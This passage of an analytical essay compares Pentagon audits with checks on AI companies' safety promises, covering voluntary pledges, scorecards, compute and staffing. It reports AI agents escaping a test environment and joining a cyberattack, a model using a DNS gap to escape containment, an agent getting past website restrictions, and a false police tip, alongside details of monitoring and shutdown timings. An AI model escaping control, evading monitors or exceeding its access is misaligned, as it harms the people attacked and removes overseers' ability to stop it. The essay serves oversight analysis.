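This is crude, because the staff included administrators as well as the "action officers" who follow individual programmes, so GAO also asked action officers about their work. Besides the heavier load and the gaps in expertise, a stopped support contract had disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and they had lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified work. These shortfalls are separate, so hiring more people would not restore the data, and new staff without the right expertise would reduce the workload but not the number of missed faults.

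The evidence is limited because action officers have an interest in saying that they are overworked, and GAO reported a greater risk of undetected faults but did not report that any weapon had failed because of the cuts. It also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. The timing is harder to defend, because in June 2026, a year after the cuts, the office was still analysing, at Congress's request, whether its workforce matched its workload.

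By August the office had also removed its reports from its public website, although the law requires it to publish the annual ones. A defence official explained that adversaries could use AI tools to assemble a detailed picture of American weaknesses from them. That danger is real, but the reports had been public for years, so adversaries had already had time to copy them. The decision is most likely to hurt outside analysts who, like those at CSIS, have to work from published documents.

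### What the auditors leave out

Auditors take the promise as given. GAO could establish that the testing office had too few people to oversee 173 programmes, but it did not review whether the office should oversee all of them. Auditors' findings also tend to come late. The commissions reviewed strategies the Pentagon had already adopted, CBO reported six months after Boyle's letter, and GAO's review came out thirteen months after Hegseth's order.

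Their legal access also has limits. The commissioners could read secret documents but not publish their contents, and CBO had to estimate the interceptor stock from outside.

These audits mostly leave out the opponent. CBO's method requires a count of missiles bought and fired, but no estimate of how many missiles China is building or how its leaders view the American shortage. A net assessor would start with those estimates, and would probably chart both countries' stocks over twenty years instead of only the American stock over five. But the same assessor might never have examined the testing office, because it has no rival to compare it with.

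Both kinds of work exist on munitions. In a 2016 study of a long war, ONA warned of the shortage ten years before CBO measured it. ONA identified the problem early because its study started from what an opponent could force the country to do. But the study was secret, so members of Congress could not cite it when they voted on missile orders.

Publication might not have changed those votes. The 2018 commissioners' public report had recommended a larger supply of long-range munitions that industry could expand quickly. Six years later, their successors found that American industry still could not meet the need, and wrote that past warnings, "however clear", had not succeeded.

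## What AI firms and governments promised and what they did

Congress can send in auditors to check whether the Pentagon can keep a promise, but people who check AI companies' safety promises mostly have to rely on what the companies choose to publish. Companies have made many such promises since 2023, nearly all voluntary. Most apply to frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

| Promise | Who made it | What they promised | Deadline |
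|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023–24 | 16 companies | To test models for dangers, protect them from theft, label AI-made media and publish information on risks | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, others later | To publish a safety framework with limits on risk, and not to develop or release a model they could not keep within those limits | Early 2025, for the framework |
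| Frontier safety frameworks, since 2023 | Individual developers | To test for named dangerous capabilities and add safeguards when a model has them | Depends on what the models can do |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies | To allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | None |

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the elements these frameworks share. One is a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

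In the Seoul commitments, companies also agreed to assign "sufficient resources" to their internal governance, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Nobody said how much was sufficient, so a company could hardly break this promise. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research was unusual in naming an amount.

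The Paris Call is even looser. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that it sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An auditor would struggle to find a commitment in it that signers must meet by a particular date.

### Scoring the White House pledges

The most detailed check on the White House pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the wording the companies had signed. They looked for answers in the public documents of all 16 companies up to the end of 2024, with some help from an AI search tool.

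Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 answers. They agreed on 363 (76 per cent), and the whole team settled the other 117. Much of the disagreement came from vague pledges, such as one to protect children. Meta got the point for working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with 13 per cent. Apple had signed a year after the first companies, so it had only about five months to show results. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Forum members may take the pledges more seriously, but most are also large companies with plenty of staff to write reports.

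Wang and colleagues gave a company a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised, and they ignored leaks and press reports. A company that kept 27 of its 30 promises but documented only 15 would score 50 per cent, the same as one that kept 15 and documented them all. They acknowledge that this is a problem, since only one of the eight pledges was a promise to publish anything.

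This matters most for security. Companies averaged 17 per cent on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it. Eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have good security and prefer not to describe it, and others hardly develop models at all. But for each of the three questions on the subject, at least one company met the standard, so companies can publish something useful about their security without helping thieves.

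The scoring could also favour companies to which a pledge didn't apply. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many of them because they don't make any. The average score on this pledge was 92 per cent for all 16 companies, but 84 per cent for the eight that make such media.

One question, on whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, came close to measuring means. A company could pass by showing that the team had adequate resources, authority or both. Only Google and Inflection passed, because their teams assess products before launch and may use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The researchers awarded both points for this evidence of authority, not for budgets or staff numbers. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, failed the question.

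The White House also set up no way of monitoring the pledges, which it had announced as a step towards safe AI, so researchers from three universities did the work two years later.

### Counting frameworks and grading companies

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required each company to publish its framework before a summit in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained new signers as late as February 2025. To mark the summit, OpenAI published a progress report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which said the company remained committed to fulfilling its promises.

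METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* indexes what the companies have published. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, it still listed six signers with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks. Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

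When a company publishes no framework, METR records the document as missing, which is fairer than treating the silence as proof of bad conduct. But a company can get off the list of those without a framework by publishing a weak one, and METR warns that listing a document does not mean it endorses the content. Inflection's record depends on which promise an auditor checks. It was one of only two companies to pass the question on trust and safety teams, but it missed the Seoul deadline.

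The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its experts graded nine companies from A+ to F, using 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and three companies failed. The institute notes in *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the French company Mistral came last even though the European Union leads in regulating AI safety.

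The letter grades make some gaps between companies look larger or smaller than they are. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the underlying scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. A C+ usually begins at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 and got the same grade as Google DeepMind, which scored 0.27 lower. eWeek adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

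Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, so companies lose marks for secrecy itself. Companies did best in this area, with a top grade of B+. They did worst on existential safety, which is about preparing for AI that people might be unable to control. Six of the nine companies failed that section and the top grade was a D+, so even the companies that were most open about their plans scored poorly on it.

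The reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This is a problem for any scorecard that measures conduct against current promises, because a company can improve its score by promising less.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

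Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Anthropic's policy sorted models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards against misuse and theft at each level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was slightly less firm. It described the levels as "implicitly" requiring a temporary pause in training.

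On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a new version without that commitment. In the accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) said it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that they posed little risk of helping someone make a weapon, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish.

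Anthropic also complained that governments had been slow to act, and said that some of the safeguards might be beyond any single company. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND judged this "currently not possible" and thought it would probably take help from national security agencies.

Anthropic was in effect reporting a shortfall, because its policy required means it did not have and could not buy. It had left the policy's upper levels largely undefined, and it deserves some credit for refusing to hide the shortfall by defining them so loosely that it was sure to comply.

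But a company that can't build a safeguard can still stop training, and the original promise was written for that case. The fuller explanation involves competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". If a careful company stops and careless ones carry on, the world may be no safer. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would also be acting by the time the promise became hard to keep, but they were not.

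Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless. Anthropic can answer that it changed the policy before reaching the levels it could not meet, which is probably true but doesn't resolve the complaint. People wanted a promise to stop because stopping would be hard, and Anthropic withdrew the promise as it got closer to the point where it might have to stop.

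The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company sets public goals, which it calls nonbinding, and says it will grade its own progress. It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, although Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet require outside review.

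Auditors also have to track which promise was in force. Anthropic lists four versions of the policy in the roughly three months to 26 May.

### OpenAI pauses twice

An accident tested OpenAI's framework in July 2026, when thousands of the company's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a closed test environment. Hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the episode and what followed.

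OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to safeguards that sufficiently minimise risk during development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met this commitment. A group of its leaders recommends the safeguards, management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

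On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for hacking. Kahn dates the pause to late July, but OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until 7 August, so the attack seems to have prompted the pause before the Critical threshold became a reason for it.

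The August announcement contains more detail about means than most safety documents. OpenAI admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored activity, though the figure varied a lot.

Part of the new system checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning does not always accurately describe what the model is trying to do. Extra chips would not solve this problem, which OpenAI said it knew about and had designed its training to reduce.

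OpenAI also set itself time limits, and a model's escape on 20 September tested them. The model was supposed to be offline, but it found a gap in the controls on DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the timings.

| | OpenAI's rule in August | 20 September |
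|---|---|---|
| The system raises an alert | Within 30 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
| Staff respond | Pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm | Someone acknowledged the alert after 3 minutes |
| The run stops | About an hour at most | About 2 hours 45 minutes |

The monitoring worked, but the automatic shutdown did not, and it took another two and a half hours for someone to stop the run by hand. That morning, OpenAI would have fully passed a check on whether it had installed the monitoring it promised.

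OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It said it would restart only after confirming the repair and attacking the system itself to look for other weaknesses. It also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned to train a new one from scratch. These decisions were expensive, so they are better evidence of good faith than a pledge would be, but they are also evidence that the improvements announced in August were inadequate.

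OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of this kind of training. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear power industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing the rules for it when training resumed three days later.

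OpenAI published a fuller set of safeguards on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a summary in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, the safeguards cover three stages (research, use by staff and public release), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. Training takes place offline. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the system is supposed to stop the work automatically. A central control can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program cannot stop it.

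The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. In September most of the delay came before the order, so the automatic stop, which failed last time, matters more than the speed of the switch. OpenAI says it keeps testing its barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a sensible way to find the next gap, but the company is again checking its own work.

Anthropic, by contrast, pointed to a 186-page risk report that summer and argued that it had no need to pause while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was actually stopping. Anthropic, the company best known for promising to pause, had thus withdrawn the promise and carried on, while OpenAI had paused and was about to do so again. Outsiders could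 not tell from this which company had the better safeguards, since a company may avoid pausing because its models are under control or because it has not noticed that they aren't.

### How long it takes to notice

Delays during an incident can show how well a company's staff and systems work in practice. After the Hugging Face attack, the first sign of trouble was that a service the agents were using to pass messages to one another became unstable on 4 July, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day, but Kahn reports that OpenAI did not discover the attack until 20 July. For about two weeks, OpenAI was investigating a problem without knowing how large it was.

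Other delays were longer. In June an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on a website for Australian Medicare statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. In July Anthropic's Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, and the police system marked it as spam. In October Fortune reported that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

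Both companies had promised to watch their models closely, but for weeks neither seems to have known what some of them had done. The harm in these two cases was small, but the delay is more worrying because a more capable model could do a great deal in two months.

OpenAI detected a problem within minutes during the 20 September escape and published a report on it five days later. This was a large improvement, though by then OpenAI was looking for exactly this kind of behaviour. Outsiders were still finding problems first. The research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no sign that the attempt had succeeded. In October METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used in July to monitor its internal agents.

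The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor basis for ranking its safety, because it depends on how many the company detects. If one company detects 9 of its 10 incidents, another detects 5 of its 50, and both publish everything they find, the safer and more watchful company will report nearly twice as many. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues, and any employee can now propose an incident for publication. OpenAI's count may therefore rise because its staff are reporting more.

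Response times are harder to misread, but they only show what happened on particular days. On 20 September one person acknowledged one alert within three minutes. Whether OpenAI could handle fifty alerts on the same night depends on how many people are on duty, how long each alert takes to investigate, and whether they can stop a valuable training run without approval. Auditors can't determine that capacity from a published promise or a record of the occasions when the company kept it.

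## The money, staff and computing power behind AI safety plans

AI companies rarely publish enough about their staff, authority and computing power to show how many alerts they could handle in one night. Computing power is the easiest of these to study, because outside researchers can estimate how many chips a company uses and because OpenAI once promised a specific share of its computing power to safety research.

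### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* described a plan to build an automated researcher roughly as good as a human one and then run it on "vast amounts of compute", so the team needed many chips as well as good researchers.

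OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date" to this problem over four years. The words "to date" limited the pledge to compute secured by July 2023, so later purchases would not increase it. OpenAI did not explain whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not received, or how it would spread the 20 per cent over the four years.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the team itself never learned whether it would get 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. An invented example shows how much these readings differ. A company makes the same promise when it has 100 units of compute a year, and its total then doubles each year to 200, 400 and 800.

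| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the original 100 units, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5 per cent of the original 100 units, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| Very little until the last year | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 | 1.3% |
| A fifth of whatever the company has | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

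The most generous reading of the promise costs the company fifteen times as much as the cheapest. If the company left most of the work to the end, nobody could prove that it had broken its promise until the fourth year was over, which for OpenAI will be in July 2027.

Some readers took the pledge to mean a fifth of all of OpenAI's computing power. The South China Morning Post ran a headline about a fifth of the company's computing power, and its article left out the words "to date".

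### Did OpenAI keep the promise?

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but senior executives routinely turned the team down. The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

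Five of the sources said that compute became harder to get after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said that getting compute had been a problem from the start. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its compute allocation. He and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

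This is good evidence that the team was short of compute. Most of the sources were anonymous, but Leike made the same complaint under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI had broken its pledge, which had three years left. A team that got 5 per cent a year would also have been far short of 20 per cent by then, and OpenAI had said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had also called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet", and it closed the team without ever telling it when the rest of the compute would come.

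In a letter of 22 July (US Senate, 2024), five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, what steps it was taking and, if it would not, what percentage it was spending. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment, which it said was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". NDTV reproduces a post in which Altman repeated the promise, which by then existed in several versions.

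| Date | Who was describing it | A fifth of what | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI, in its announcement | Compute secured "to date" | Aligning superintelligence, over four years |
| 22 July 2024 | The five senators | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety |
| About 1 August 2024 | OpenAI, in its reply | Computing resources it "had secured" | AI safety across the company, over several years |
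| 1 August 2024 | Altman, on X | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company |

OpenAI had reserved the compute for one problem, how to align superintelligent AI, although it was right that it had never reserved it for one team. In the announcement, OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If that existing work counts towards the 20 per cent, OpenAI could have already met part of its promise when it made it.

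An auditor could have settled the matter with ordinary business records:

- an inventory of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, in a fixed unit such as hours on one type of chip, with undelivered orders listed separately;
- a minimum amount for each year;
- a definition of the work that counted, written before the work began;
- logs of which projects had used the chips;
- the requests for compute that managers had refused.

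The refused requests would be the most useful item on the list, because only they show how much compute the researchers thought they needed. OpenAI never explained why it chose 20 per cent. The team could have received the full 20 per cent and still had too little, or it could have managed well on 10.

### Estimating compute from outside

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates how much compute five leading developers use. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides this compute into research, training and inference (running a finished model). Safety work can fall under any of these. For example, monitoring an AI agent is inference, while an experiment on making a model more honest may involve training it.

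Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers mostly rent theirs from cloud companies. A developer that promised a fifth of "its" compute could therefore mean a fifth of the compute it owns, which might be very little.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the top five developers together were probably using less than half. A rich developer whose safety team is short of chips can usually rent more, so the shortage is mostly a matter of priorities. That could change within a few years if the leading developers capture a much larger share of the world's compute. They would then increasingly have to take extra chips for safety from their other work.

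Developers could publish the figures. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures, including how a company allocates its compute. Anthropic presents this as a measure of the resources that go into making models more capable, which could be compared with those that go into safety. Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. If it does, they should be able to check the kind of usage logs that nobody outside OpenAI could see in 2024.

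Readers will also have to check what each percentage is a percentage of. OpenAI's estimate of 20 per cent for its new monitoring, for example, was relative to the compute used by the activity being monitored. If that activity uses 30 of every 100 units of compute, the monitoring uses 6.

### Counting the staff

OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when the company disbanded it and reassigned them internally. This did not immediately change OpenAI's total number of researchers, so a company-wide headcount would not have shown it. Fortune (2024) reported that by August, nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person) had left OpenAI.

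One of them, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, co-wrote a study that appeared on Anthropic's alignment blog two years later. When a researcher moves between companies, one team grows and another shrinks, but the field stays the same size. Adding up the companies' new hires will therefore overestimate the field's growth.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) raises the question of how well headcounts measure capacity for safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built AI agents to correct ten failings in another model, such as deception, one at a time. Each agent searched the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and kept trying to improve the model's scores on safety tests. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests.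 The agents' best methods did better than the researchers' methods, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

Eight hours is a short time for research, and the study covered only failings that a test can score. Chen and colleagues chose such failings partly because automated researchers can be dangerous when people have to judge the work themselves and may miss errors. But where good tests exist, a small team with plenty of compute may now achieve more than a large team without it. If each run takes half an hour, 1,000 chips could complete 48,000 training runs a day, not counting the compute that the agents use. A team of 25 could not read all those results, so the team's size would matter mainly for deciding what to test and checking the most important findings.

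### Money

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026 gave outsiders an unusually detailed view of its finances. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute. According to Fortune, a filing a week later disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

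Mowshowitz read the relevant parts closely, and his list of ten main points includes Anthropic's cash, profits and compute commitments, but no figure for safety spending or safety staff. US accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development spending, but do not require an AI developer to say how much of it went to safety.

Mowshowitz also thinks the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company addressing investors has an obvious reason to do that, so it may not reveal much about what Anthropic will do. Anthropic's contractual commitments are more worrying, because it has to find most of the $800 billion from future revenue or new investors. It could cut its safety budget without breaking any contracts, so safety research would be among the easier things to postpone if revenue disappointed.

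Governments have much less to spend. In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in the 2024 financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $185 million a day, which is more than the British sum every day and the American sum about every hour and a half. The comparison is a little unfair, because an institute that tests models does not have to pay to build them. But the companies' growth adds to its work. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion a year earlier, so an institute whose budget tripled over that year would have ended it with a quarter as much money per dollar of Anthropic's sales as it had at the start.

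### Authority and time

The Superalignment team had an important task and a public promise of compute, but it could not overrule the executives who refused its requests. That power belongs to a company's board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of its directors. The seven founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, through a single special share.

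On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he describes as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Even a determined trust could hardly replace directors who neglected safety quickly enough to stop a training run that had gone wrong that night. Someone on duty needs permission to stop the run, and a company can grant or withdraw that permission without changing its securities filings.

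Companies can hire staff and buy computing power, but they cannot buy time, which has been getting scarcer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI model can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. In 2024 the best systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and fifteen months later they had nearly solved it. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. That change took six months, while OpenAI's pledge was to last four years. A safety team that had to wait one quarter for its next budget would have missed half of those six months.

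The evaluators are also short of time. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks that take at least 16 hours, but this was near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. More money would help METR write them, but it would still have to finish before the next model arrived.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring companies to pay for safety. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", the EU's term for a risk of severe, large-scale harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

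Companies that sign it agree to create, carry out and update a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Under a separate commitment on responsibilities, they must also give the people who manage these risks appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. "Appropriate" is nearly as vague as "sufficient" was in the Seoul commitments. But the amount has to suit the risk, so unlike a fixed share of the compute secured in July 2023, it should rise as models become more dangerous.

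The code also has a comparative standard. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. An inspector could therefore ask why one company's tests are worse than a rival's. But even the best company in a weak industry could have too few staff to carry out its own framework.

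The European Commission can now try to find out how much money, staff and computing power companies put behind their safety plans. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls began only a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies send their safety frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

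California relies more on public disclosure. Under SB 53, signed in September 2025, the largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also describe their internal governance, but the law sets no minimum for safety staff, spending or compute. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later, takes a similar approach.

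SB 53 inadvertently gives companies good reason to leave staffing numbers out of the frameworks they publish, because they must follow those frameworks. A company that promised to keep thirty people on its monitoring team would break the law if it kept twenty, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise "sufficient" staff. California could then check whether the company followed its framework, but would have no staffing number to check against.

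### What counts as safety work

A law that did set a minimum would have to define safety work, and the definition could matter more than the minimum. Suppose that a company uses 1,000 units of compute, some of them for the following:

| Work | Units | Running total | Running total as a share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling more capable future models | 10 | 10 | 1% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 15 | 25 | 2.5% |
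| Monitoring the company's own AI agents | 40 | 65 | 6.5% |
| Blocking misuse by customers | 60 | 125 | 12.5% |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 75 | 200 | 20% |

The company can truthfully report any share from 1 to 20 per cent. There is a reasonable case for counting even the last row as safety work, because OpenAI's 2023 announcement named reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a current technique for alignment. But this training also makes a model pleasant to use, so a company with no interest in safety would pay for much of it anyway. An auditor should therefore ask what the company would have spent without the promise. That is as hard to establish as what the Soviet Union would have spent on air defence without American bombers.

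Double counting is easier to catch. A company might report a safety budget of $120 million and safety compute worth $50 million, even though the $50 million came out of that budget. It might count the same monitoring work under both security and safety. And if it pays an outside group to test its models, both organisations may count the testers among their safety staff.

Some spending adds little capacity because researchers also need enough computing power to do their work. If 25 researchers each need 40 chips for their experiments, the team needs 1,000 chips. With only 200, it can fully supply five researchers. Hiring 25 more would double the salary bill without producing any more experiments, yet it would look like progress in a report that listed only staff and spending.

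Prices can also mislead, as they did when the CIA was estimating the cost of Soviet forces. If a company doubles the pay of its 50 safety researchers to stop rivals from hiring them, it spends twice as much on their salaries and still has 50 researchers. The CIA at least started by counting tanks and ships, whereas anyone who starts from a safety budget has to guess what the money bought.

A percentage, like the Soviet defence burden, shows how much of the available resources an effort takes up, but not how large the effort is. A company that spends 2 per cent of 1,000 units on safety research makes a smaller sacrifice than one that spends 20 per cent of 50, but it spends twice as much.

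## How to run a net assessment of an AI safety plan

To judge whether a company's safety resources are enough, an assessor has to start from what the company has promised, work out what each promise will take, and see how the requirements and the resources are changing. Readers could not judge this from the company's safety budget, staff numbers and computing power alone, even if it published them in full. Several people have worked on parts of this problem.

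### What others have proposed

Some writers on catastrophic risk have suggested using net assessment's tools to study long-term competition over AI. They would examine what motivates the teams at each AI company, who makes the decisions, and whether one competitor could prompt another to spend more on safety. A company could answer these questions about its rivals and still not know whether it has enough testers of its own.

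CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) is probably the closest thing to a published net assessment of AI. It considers how the United States and China might gain or lose power from artificial general intelligence (AGI), and describes five ways this could happen, including faster economic growth, new military capabilities and a large-scale loss of control. CNAS treats loss of control as one influence on the balance between the two countries, and does not set out to check whether their developers have the means to prevent it. The paper also goes well beyond diagnosis by making nine recommendations.

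*Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (2024) applies net assessment to the narrower question of what a competitor's models could do. It uses a leaked dataset called Zhousidun as a clue, and recommends that analysts train similar models to find out. This is a clever way to study a competitor from outside, but it wouldn't reveal that a company has too few testers, because that shortage doesn't produce a dataset that analysts could train on.

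American legislators also want to know how their country compares with its rivals, which was the Office of Net Assessment's question. Dang's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* describes a draft bill that would give the State Department 180 days to compare Chinese AI systems with American ones. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Assess US Competitiveness in Emerging Technologies* describes another bill, which would create an office to judge whether the United States can win a technological race against rivals such as China.

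Outside auditors would come closer to checking whether companies can do what they said. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts examine developers' confidential records, check whether their safety and security claims are true, and judge their practices against relevant standards. It describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which would justify more confidence than the one below. The costs in the table come from the paper, which calls them very uncertain.

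| Level | Length | Rough cost | What an auditor could learn about means |
|---|---|---|---|
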